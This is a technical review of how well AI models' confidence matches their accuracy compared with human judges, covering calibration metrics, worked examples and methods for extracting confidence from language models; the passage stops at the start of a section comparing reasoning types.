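# Calibration of AI Confidence Against Human Intuitive Judgement

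## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between how sure a judge is and how often that judge is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a person who answers quickly from experience and to an AI model that attaches a probability to its answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) traces the idea back about 75 years and counts 82 ways of measuring it. Studies of people and language models mostly use three or four of them.

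Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that a patient has one disease, and a model is 80% sure that it is another. Going with the larger number makes sense only if the two numbers mean the same thing, and usually nobody has checked. Checking would require records of how often this doctor has been right when about 70% sure, and how often the model has been right when it reported 80%. If the doctor had been right 75% of the time and the model 60%, the doctor's diagnosis would be the better bet despite the lower number. The records would have to come from cases like this one. They would also somewhat overstate how reliable both are here, because they include easy cases on which doctor and model agreed, whereas in this case at least one of them is wrong. The doctor may also have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick,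 Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for the same patient for years.

Both a model's confidence and a human's may be unrelated to accuracy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system in a primary care clinic and found no association between the model's confidence and the accuracy of its diagnoses, although its confidence rose as the conversations went on. Earlier studies had also found no association between physicians' confidence and their accuracy.

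### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to its own answer being correct. A model can write the number out, or a researcher can derive one from the model's internals or its repeated answers, and the same measures apply either way. A judge is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c that the judge uses,

Pr(answer is right | confidence = c) = c.

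Calibration can only be measured over a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Ten answers given at 70% confidence are well calibrated if seven of them are right.

The definition does not specify which cases to group together, and this choice affects whether a judge counts as calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of cases, so a judge is calibrated if the confidence given to each group matches the actual frequency in that group. A judge who always quotes the overall average is calibrated if all cases form one group, but if every case is its own group, a judge must know the true probability of each case to be calibrated. A claim that a model "is calibrated" relies on a grouping somewhere between these extremes, and it is little evidence of calibration on a type of case that was not grouped separately.

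Overall calibration can hide overconfidence on particular kinds of cases. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions it got every answer right while reporting 75% to 85% confidence. But on moderate cases with conflicting signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression, it was right 44.4% of the time at a mean confidence of 72.8%. That condition had only nine trials, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a doctor who relied on the overall record for such a patient would have expected the model's accuracy to be higher than its confidence, when it was lower.

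Discrimination, sometimes called metacognitive sensitivity or resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A judge with no discrimination reports much the same confidence whether right or wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, came close to this on children's wrist X-rays. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports that the model gave a confidence of 90 on 99.4% of the images, and that its average was 90.0 both on the images it read correctly and on those it misread. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found something similar in dermatology. Three models rated their own leading diagnosis at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 on average over 318 cases, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. Because the ratings varied so little, a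 clinic that referred the low-confidence cases to a specialist would not catch the cases on which the dermatologists themselves were unsure.

### One example through every measure

A judge answers 20 questions. On 10 of them, the judge is 90% confident and gets 7 right. On the other 10, the judge is 60% confident and gets 6 right. Accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and mean confidence is 75%.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

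ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The bin at 90% has a gap of 0.2 and the bin at 60% has none. Each holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the judge is too sure or not sure enough. To find out, researchers subtract accuracy from mean confidence, which here gives 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10 of overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that they averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, or 9 points of overconfidence.

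**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require bins, and lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60%, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. This judge had 7 right and 3 wrong answers at 90%, and 6 right and 4 wrong at 60%, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.245. That is barely better than the 0.25 the judge would have scored by reporting 50% every time.

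If the true chance of being right is p and the judge reports c, the expected squared difference is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when c = p. Reporting too much or too little confidence therefore worsens the average score, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you win, with a tie counting as half a win. The example has 13 right answers (7 at 90% confidence and 6 at 60%) and 7 wrong ones (3 at 90% and 4 at 60%), which makes 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs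 (7 × 4), the two are tied in 45 (21 at 90% and 24 at 60%), and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the other 18. AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.555, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Li and Steyvers (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that this differs from the AUROC common in machine learning and medicine, which measures how well a score ranks patients with a disease above patients without it. The wrist X-ray study reports the medical kind (0.518 for Gemini), so its figure cannot be compared with the 0.555 here.

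The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

- Calibration error (Murphy's "reliability", where confusingly a lower value is better) is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy: 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.02.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy: 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.65)² + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.65)² = 0.0025.
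- Outcome uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

The three terms combine to 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245, as before. Nearly all of this judge's score comes from outcome uncertainty. Calibration error added 0.02 to the score, while resolution subtracted only 0.0025, so a judge with the same answers who reported 65% confidence throughout would have scored better.

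The sum is exact only if all the answers in a bin share one confidence value. This is often nearly true of people, and of models that write out round numbers, but for continuous values the parts depend on how the answers are binned. Lane points out that if every answer has its own value, the resolution and uncertainty terms cancel and the split gives no information. Another problem arises only when judges rate confidence in their own answers. A judge who gets everything wrong and reports 0% every time earns a perfect Brier score of 0, so the score means little without the judge's accuracy.

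The table sets the example beside three other ways of attaching confidence to the same 20 answers.

| Confidence given to 13 right and 7 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on ten (7 right), 60% on ten (6 right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| The same, with 90% lowered to 70% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every right answer, 55% on every wrong one | 0.45 | 0.210 | 1 |

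The judge who always reports 65% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most people would rather work with the judge who reports 60% for every right answer and 55% for every wrong one. That judge is badly calibrated, but anyone who has seen the record can read "60%" as "certainly right" and "55%" as "certainly wrong". Lowering 90% to 70% in the original example is a smaller adjustment of the same kind. It removes the calibration error without changing AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same. Li and Steyvers treat the two properties so differently because calibration can often be corrected afterwards, while better discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

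### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point per bin. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has two points, one on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6) and one below it at (0.9, 0.7). Lane recommends placing each point at its bin's mean confidence rather than at the bin's midpoint, which can mislead when the answers cluster towards one end of the bin.

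The diagram does not show discrimination directly, but the heights of the points give a sense of it. If they are all about the same, accuracy is about the same at every level of confidence. The number of answers behind each point also matters. A calibrated judge who gives ten answers with 90% confidence would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so a point at (0.9, 0.7) based on ten answers is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The same point based on 100 answers would leave almost no doubt. Good diagrams therefore include error bars, or a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated judge's points would stray by chance.

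The choice of bins can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. If the judge in the example had got 8 of the ten 60% answers right instead of 6, separate bins would show confidence 0.2 too low in one and 0.2 too high in the other, and ECE would be 0.20. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and ECE would be 0.

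Real data show milder versions of this. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECE values from 0.133 to 0.156 for one set of confidences under five binning rules, though all five ranked the uncorrected confidences and two corrected versions in the same order. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that ECE shifted by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's confidences were one of a few values, such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly put many answers in a different bin. ECE also tends to fall as the number of answers grows, even if the judge's calibration stays the same, so Lane is wary of comparing values from datasets of different sizes.

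One remedy is to set the bins from the data. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises. In the altered example, this would produce a flat line at 75%, showing that the judge's 90% and 60% meant the same thing.

ECE also ignores discrimination, and no choice of bins fixes that. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared two confidence signals on 842 questions answered by small open models of the Qwen2.5 family. One was the models' stated confidence, and the other was the agreement among ten sampled answers to each question. Stated confidence had the better ECE with 10 bins (0.033 against 0.068), but it was the less useful signal, with half the resolution (0.032 against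 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Only 28% of the answers were right, and stated confidence, after a correction, clustered near that base rate. A third signal, which a small classifier read from the models' hidden activations, looked level with stated confidence with 10 bins (an ECE of 0.034) but clearly worse with 15 (0.050).

Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised the squared error of its stated confidence. The model shifted its reports among a few values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy, but it got no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Readers should therefore look for AUROC or resolution alongside ECE when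 a paper claims improved calibration.

### Log-odds

Percentages are awkward for combining two judgements because equal steps in percentage points do not represent equal amounts of evidence. Moving from 50% to 59% takes little evidence, while moving from 90% to 99% takes much more, because the chance of error must fall from one in ten to one in a hundred. Log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds, so 20% becomes −1.39.

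On this scale, independent pieces of evidence can be added. The doctor's and the model's judgements can be combined this way under three simplifying assumptions: only the two diagnoses are possible, both were equally likely at the outset, and the errors of doctor and model are unrelated. Taken at face value, the doctor's 70% contributes +0.85 to the doctor's diagnosis and the model's 80% contributes −1.39. The sum is −0.54, which gives the doctor's diagnosis a probability of 37% and makes the model's more likely. Correcting only for calibration, by replacing the reported numbers with the track records (75% and 60%), reverses the result. The sum becomes 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69, which is a probability of 67% for the doctor's diagnosis.

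Log-odds also give a compact description of how someone is miscalibrated. The model of calibration errors in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) is a straight line on this scale:

log-odds of actual frequency = α × log-odds of stated probability + β

Perfect calibration is α = 1 and β = 0. An α below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, and β measures a general tilt towards one outcome. The 300 novices in that experiment judged whether images of white blood cells showed a kind of cell that can indicate cancer. Their α started at about 0.28, so, ignoring β, a stated 90% corresponded to a calibrated probability of about 65%.

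### Three ways of working together

A person and a model can share a task in three basic ways, which Nalisnick and colleagues call assistance, combination and delegation. In assistance, the person sees the model's answer before deciding, as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside an image model's output. In combination, a formula or another model merges both judgements into a final one. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, using classifications from volunteers and a neural network. In delegation, each case goes to either the person or the model. For example, online platforms let a model remove plainly prohibited content and pass ambiguous posts to a human moderator.

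Assistance, combination by formula and delegation make different demands on confidence. Assistance works only if the person interprets the model's confidence correctly. A formula uses confidence values as given, so they must already be calibrated or the formula must include a correction. Delegation depends on being able to tell in advance whether the person or the model is more likely to be right on a given case, and a judge's confidence doesn't help with this if it is the same for every case.

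All three aim at complementarity, which means a joint judgement more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition in terms of loss, meaning any measure of error such as the Brier score or the share of wrong answers:

loss of the team < the smaller of (loss of the person, loss of the model)

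All three losses have to come from the same cases. If the person's Brier score is 0.20, the model's is 0.18 and the team's is 0.19, the model has helped the person, but the team has not achieved complementarity because the model would have done better alone.

The possible gain from choosing between a doctor's answer and a model's depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the doctor is right on 70 of 100 patients and the model on 80, with both right on 60. Then only the doctor is right on 10, only the model on 20, and neither on the other 10. Always choosing the right answer when either has it would get 90 patients right, and getting more right would require an answer that neither proposed. If the model were instead right on every patient the doctor got right, choosing between them could never beat the model alone.

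Ferrario and colleagues are right to stress the limits of the definition of complementarity. Someone has to know the true answers to compute the losses, so complementarity describes past cases, and a doctor cannot use it to decide how to treat the current patient. It is also relative, so two poor judges satisfy it if they are slightly less poor together. It ignores the size of the gain and the time and attention required to achieve it, and an average over all patients can hide a group for whom the team does worse than the model alone.

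## Getting a confidence figure from an AI model

Language models do not give a confidence figure with each answer by default, so someone has to extract one. Five methods are common, and they can give very different figures for the same answer.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | The answer as the model generates it | A probability for each piece of text | Almost none | Log-probabilities from the provider, or the model's weights |
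| Stated percentage | A request for a number | One number, usually round and high | A few words of output | Text only |
| Stated distribution | A request to divide 100% among the possible answers | A number for every listed answer | A longer response | Text only |
| Agreement | The same question, sent several times | The share of responses giving the commonest answer | One full response per sample | Text only |
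| Activation probe | The model's hidden activations | A probability that the answer is right | Almost none, after training on thousands of marked answers | The model's weights |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with the letter B, the probability it gave to B can serve as its confidence. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of several tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.68, but joint probabilities shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms instead and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 0.88 here.

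The probability a model assigns to its answer measures how likely it was to write those words, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be true. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but the probability is split between the two wordings.

Reasoning models add another problem, because their reasoning has usually settled the answer before they state it. The final token can then get a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, an open model family with an optional reasoning mode. In the 8-billion-parameter version, right answers tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower probabilities when it was on. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language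 Models*, also found token probabilities unreliable on competition mathematics. For three small open models, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for the percentages that the same models wrote out.

The rest of the distribution can be more informative than the top probability. Its entropy, −Σ p ln p, is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with a token probability of at least 0.95, so the top probabilities differed little. Entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen-8B.

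Researchers can also read the distribution before the model reasons. Sarfati and colleagues gave a forecasting model with 32 billion parameters an empty reasoning section to force an immediate answer, then computed the entropy over its eight most likely answers. The model was right about 56% of the time in the third of questions with the lowest entropy, compared with 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. This method takes 50 to 70 times less compute than a full response. But the forced answer matched the model's usual, reasoned answer on only 67% of the questions, so the confidence figure sometimes applies to a different answer from the one the user sees.

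### A stated percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any chat model and needs only one response.

The main drawback is that the confidence figures cluster at a few high values. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and the figures for wrong answers clustered at the same values as those for right ones.

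The numbers are still useful. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. A single stated percentage had an average AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in science and related subjects, and 0.685 in the humanities.

Elaborate requests did not help much. The same researchers compared a plain request with one that told the model to check its reasoning and one that told it to reflect on its certainty. The plain request did best in mathematics and science, and the three were within 0.04 of each other everywhere. In mathematics, having the model reread and rate its reasoning in a second pass improved on the plain request by at most 0.006, which hardly justifies the extra pass.

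### A stated distribution

A single percentage covers only the answer the model chose. If a model gives pneumonia a 60% probability, the other 40% could belong to one other diagnosis or be spread over ten, and a doctor who suspects a pulmonary embolism would like to know which.

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompted models to list all the possible answers and assign them probabilities that add up to 1. For questions whose possible answers could not all be listed, they added "None of the above" as an option. A doctor asking for a diagnosis might get pneumonia 0.60, pulmonary embolism 0.25, heart failure 0.10 and none of the above 0.05. The most probable entry, pneumonia, is the model's answer and 0.60 is its confidence, but the doctor also gets a figure for the embolism.

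The method improved calibration and discrimination with little change in accuracy. On three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical, GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.263 with a single percentage to 0.136 with the method, and its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760. On two open-answer tests, its ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.100 and its AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.718. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models also improved, although the smallest, Qwen3-4B, still had an ECE of 0.331 on the open-answer tests.

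Much of the benefit seems to come from requiring the numbers to add up to 100%. Without that rule, a model can give two competing answers a total of 110%. GPT-4.1's ECE on the multiple-choice tests rose back to 0.223 when the rule was removed. The "None of the above" entry mattered most for the small model, whose ECE on open answers was 0.501 without it.

Mathematics is the exception. On a set of olympiad problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. This is probably because, as Wang, Ma and Liu suggest, a derivation leads to one result without producing plausible alternatives along the way.

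### Agreement among repeated answers

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a hospital sends one case to a model ten times, and the responses name pneumonia seven times, pulmonary embolism twice and heart failure once. The majority answer is pneumonia, and

agreement = samples giving the commonest answer / all samples = 7/10 = 0.7.

If the answers are free-form, a person or another model also has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Counting "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different answers would understate the model's confidence.

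The 0.7 is the share of samples that answered "pneumonia", not the probability that the patient has it. With only ten samples, the model's long-run rate of answering "pneumonia" could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. When Sarfati and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0 for a forecasting model, average agreement fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37% over most of that range.

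A more serious problem is that all ten samples can share the same error, because they come from the same model and the same prompt. The procedure is closer to asking one doctor ten times than to asking ten doctors. If the model learned a false rule of thumb in training, or tends to favour the first option on a list, every sample may repeat the mistake. Agreement among the samples therefore reflects only the uncertainty that makes the model's answers vary.

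Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives the clearest numbers on how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants ran OpenAI models 50 times per question, producing 265,000 samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions, which weakens the evidence. But Ding later reran 48 of the questions with fixed versions and again found that the larger model was more consistent but not more accurate.

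Those models had no built-in reasoning mode, and reasoning appears to make the problem worse. Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question match. If all ten diagnoses above were wrong, this chance would be (7 × 6 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 0.49. Switching reasoning on raised the chance of a match in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two sizes of Qwen3. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so voting did not become less useful overall. But the remaining errors were more likely to have high agreement, which made them look like right answers.

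Larger models do not solve this either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats in every sample stay as common or become more common. Using a second model helps because different models often repeat different errors, but this is only a partial safeguard. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

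### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Agreement and stated confidence fail in somewhat different ways, so using both might work better than using either. Del and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, and then averaged that with agreement:

combined score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × mean stated confidence of the agreeing samples

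If the seven pneumonia responses had an average stated confidence of 90%, the combined score would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80. The table shows the average AUROC across the three models.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related | Humanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
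| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In every domain, the combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. Increasing the combined score's samples from two to eight added 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other domains, but took four times as much computation.

The arithmetic helps explain why two samples do so well. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so agreement alone leaves most questions tied. A disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence. Models rarely state less than 50%, so nearly every question on which the samples agree ranks above every question on which they differ, and stated confidence sorts the questions within each group. This probably also explains why changing the weights from 0.5 made little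 difference.

The mathematics average is less certain than the others because a third of its weight comes from a set of only 60 contest problems. Ding also found no benefit from combining signals in a test with GPT-4.1-mini, but that test had only 50 questions and wide margins of error. The Tartu result is based on far more data and seems more reliable.

A combined score helps in deciding how far to trust an answer, but confidence may not help in choosing between answers. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five tests, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

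### A probe on hidden activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to the next token. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand questions with known answers and save its activations at one or more layers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Pool the activations across the tokens of each response into a single list of numbers x, for example by averaging, and fit weights w and a constant b so that log-odds of being right = w · x + b.
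4. Choose the layer and the type of pooling on a second set of questions, and measure performance on a third.

A probe doesn't change the model, and reading it takes almost no computation once it is trained. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. Forecasts the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% came true 44% of the time. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The difference was larger for two general-purpose models, whose probes were each trained on 11,835 marked forecasts. The probe had an ECE of 0.054 against 0.287 for the stated probabilities of GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 for those of GLM-4.5-Air.

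These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because it was trained on marked answers and the stated probabilities were not adjusted using any. In the first model the two signals had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), so fitting a correction to the stated probabilities might have closed most of the gap. The researchers did apply such a correction on contest mathematics, to a version of Qwen3-8B with calibration training, and its stated confidence then had a slightly better ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

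The stronger argument for probes is that they are better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a correction cannot improve. On the same mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.929 for that model and 0.894 for ordinary Qwen3-8B. Token probabilities, the best alternative, reached 0.865 and 0.752.

A probe's calibration can also get worse on unfamiliar questions. On forecasting questions from a different news source, the first probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140, though the stated probabilities were even worse, at 0.178.

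### The gap between stated and internal confidence

A model's activations may contain a better estimate of whether its answer is right than the confidence it writes out. Miao and Ungar argue that models represent the two quantities separately. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and trained two kinds of linear probe. One predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would write. Both kinds worked, but they relied on different directions in activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

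The prompt also mattered. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar therefore recommend asking for confidence in a separate pass.

They also showed that pushing Mistral-7B's activations along the confidence direction changes the confidence it states. Its average stated confidence on MATH rose from 23% with a strong negative push to 99% with a strong positive one. When they used the accuracy probe to set the push for each question, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033.

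This is good evidence that small models contain more information about their accuracy than they write out. Stated confidence may still be related to accuracy, because readings along two perpendicular directions can rise and fall together from question to question. The reasoning models in the Tartu study also had AUROCs of around 0.7, even though they gave answer and confidence in one response. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, found that a model forms a representation of confidence while answering, before it reaches any request for a rating, and that this representation contains information that token probabilities lack. A stated percentage is probably a distorted report of a real signal. It is unclear whether the distortion takes the same form in much larger models, since Miao and Ungar tested none above 8 billion parameters.

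Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, the removal changed the stated forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those cases the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's output followed the changes in the forecast much more closely than the reasoning did.

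The tone of the reasoning can also mislead. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined seven models on five datasets covering mathematics, science, law, expert knowledge and everyday inference. Another model scored how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these scores with three estimates of internal confidence, based on token probabilities, hidden states and resampled steps. They scored the match at each step as 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|. Averages for the two main models were mostly between 0.65 and 0.79.

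Those averages are hard to interpret because the scales are partly arbitrary. The token-probability estimate, for example, is a raw score divided by 8 and capped at 1, and a different divisor would change the match. Comparisons within one scale are more convincing. After training on long reasoning traces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote more hesitantly on graduate-level questions, with its decisiveness dropping from 0.96 to 0.58, while its hidden-state confidence stayed at about 0.92.

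The study also shows that "internal confidence" depends on how it is estimated. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the one from resampling. An internal estimate may also fail to track accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B correctly answered 63% of olympiad mathematics problems but only 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, yet its hidden-state confidence was similar on both, at 0.76 and 0.71. Unlike the probes of Sarfati and colleagues, that estimate had never been fitted to right and wrong answers, which is probably why it tracked accuracy so poorly.

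### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on access to the model and on the kind of answer.

1. **With the weights and a few thousand marked answers**, train a probe. The marked answers should resemble the cases that the team will face. Without enough of them, use one of the text-only methods below.
2. **With log-probabilities but no weights**, use token probabilities for short answers in a fixed format, such as a letter or yes/no, with reasoning switched off. If reasoning is on, first check on marked answers that a higher probability really does go with being right.
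3. **With text only and a short answer**, such as a diagnosis or a choice from a list, ask for a distribution over all the options, including "None of the above" if the list may be incomplete.
4. **With text only and a long derivation**, as in mathematics, draw two samples, ask for a percentage with each, and use the combined score. If the two answers differ, treat the case as low-confidence.
5. **With text only and a free-form answer**, such as a report, find the claim on which the decision depends and turn it into a question with a short answer, for example "Does this patient need surgery?" Then use the method for short answers. A single percentage for a whole report is hard to interpret, because some of its claims may be right and others wrong.

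If every step of a long answer matters, Gani and colleagues' method can help, though it takes more computation. They kept the text up to a given step, sampled ten short continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. A response with 20 steps, the maximum, needs 200 continuations. The method can show a reviewer which steps are unstable, but the share of consistent continuations is not a probability of being right: DeepSeek-R1-8B averaged 0.73 on the olympiad problems and 0.65 on Humanity's Last Exam.

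Whatever the method, a team should keep the model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and number of samples fixed, because a track record collected under one set of conditions may not apply under another. In Althoubi's experiment, switching on reasoning was enough to reverse what a high token probability meant.

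## Whether AI confidence tracks correctness in different kinds of reasoning

The kind of question can also change what a confidence figure means, so good calibration on trivia is no guarantee of good calibration on logic puzzles. Studies of language models cover these kinds of reasoning:

- Factual recall means retrieving a stored fact, such as the author of a novel.
- Deduction means working out what must follow from given premises, as in a seating puzzle.
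- Mathematics covers both calculation and proof.
- Causal reasoning means judging what produced an outcome, or what would change it.
- Analogical reasoning means carrying a relation found in one case over to another.
- Forecasting means giving a probability for something that has not happened yet.
- Clinical diagnosis means choosing the illness that best explains a patient's history and findings.
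- Long multi-step tasks are those in which a model works as an agent, searching, using tools and acting many times before it finishes.

The categories overlap. A diagnosis, for example, takes recalled facts as well as causal reasoning.

### Recall compared with reasoning

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, answered questions from 38 tasks. They then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the question had taken and their ability to answer it. Three other models sorted the tasks by kind of reasoning, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers then compared AUROC across the kinds of reasoning, allowing for task difficulty and differences between models.

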